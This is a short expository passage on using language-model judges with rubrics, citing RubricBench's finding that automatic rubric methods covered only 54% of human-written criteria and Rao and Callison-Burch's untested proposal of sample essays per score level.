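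A rubric doesn't reveal everything that affects the scores. A judge may habitually accept partial evidence or add requirements of its own, and developers have to discover this by testing, just as they would with a trained judge. Rubrics written by models need particular care because, in *RubricBench*, the best automatic method covered only 54% of the criteria that people had written. Most of the items each method produced matched none of the human-written criteria.

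Labels can also contain useful knowledge that the guideline leaves out, such as how many grammar errors are normal for a learner. A judge trained on the raters' scores could learn this without anyone describing it. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest giving judges a sample essay for each level. This might supply the missing convention while keeping the criteria open to inspection, but they haven't tested it.
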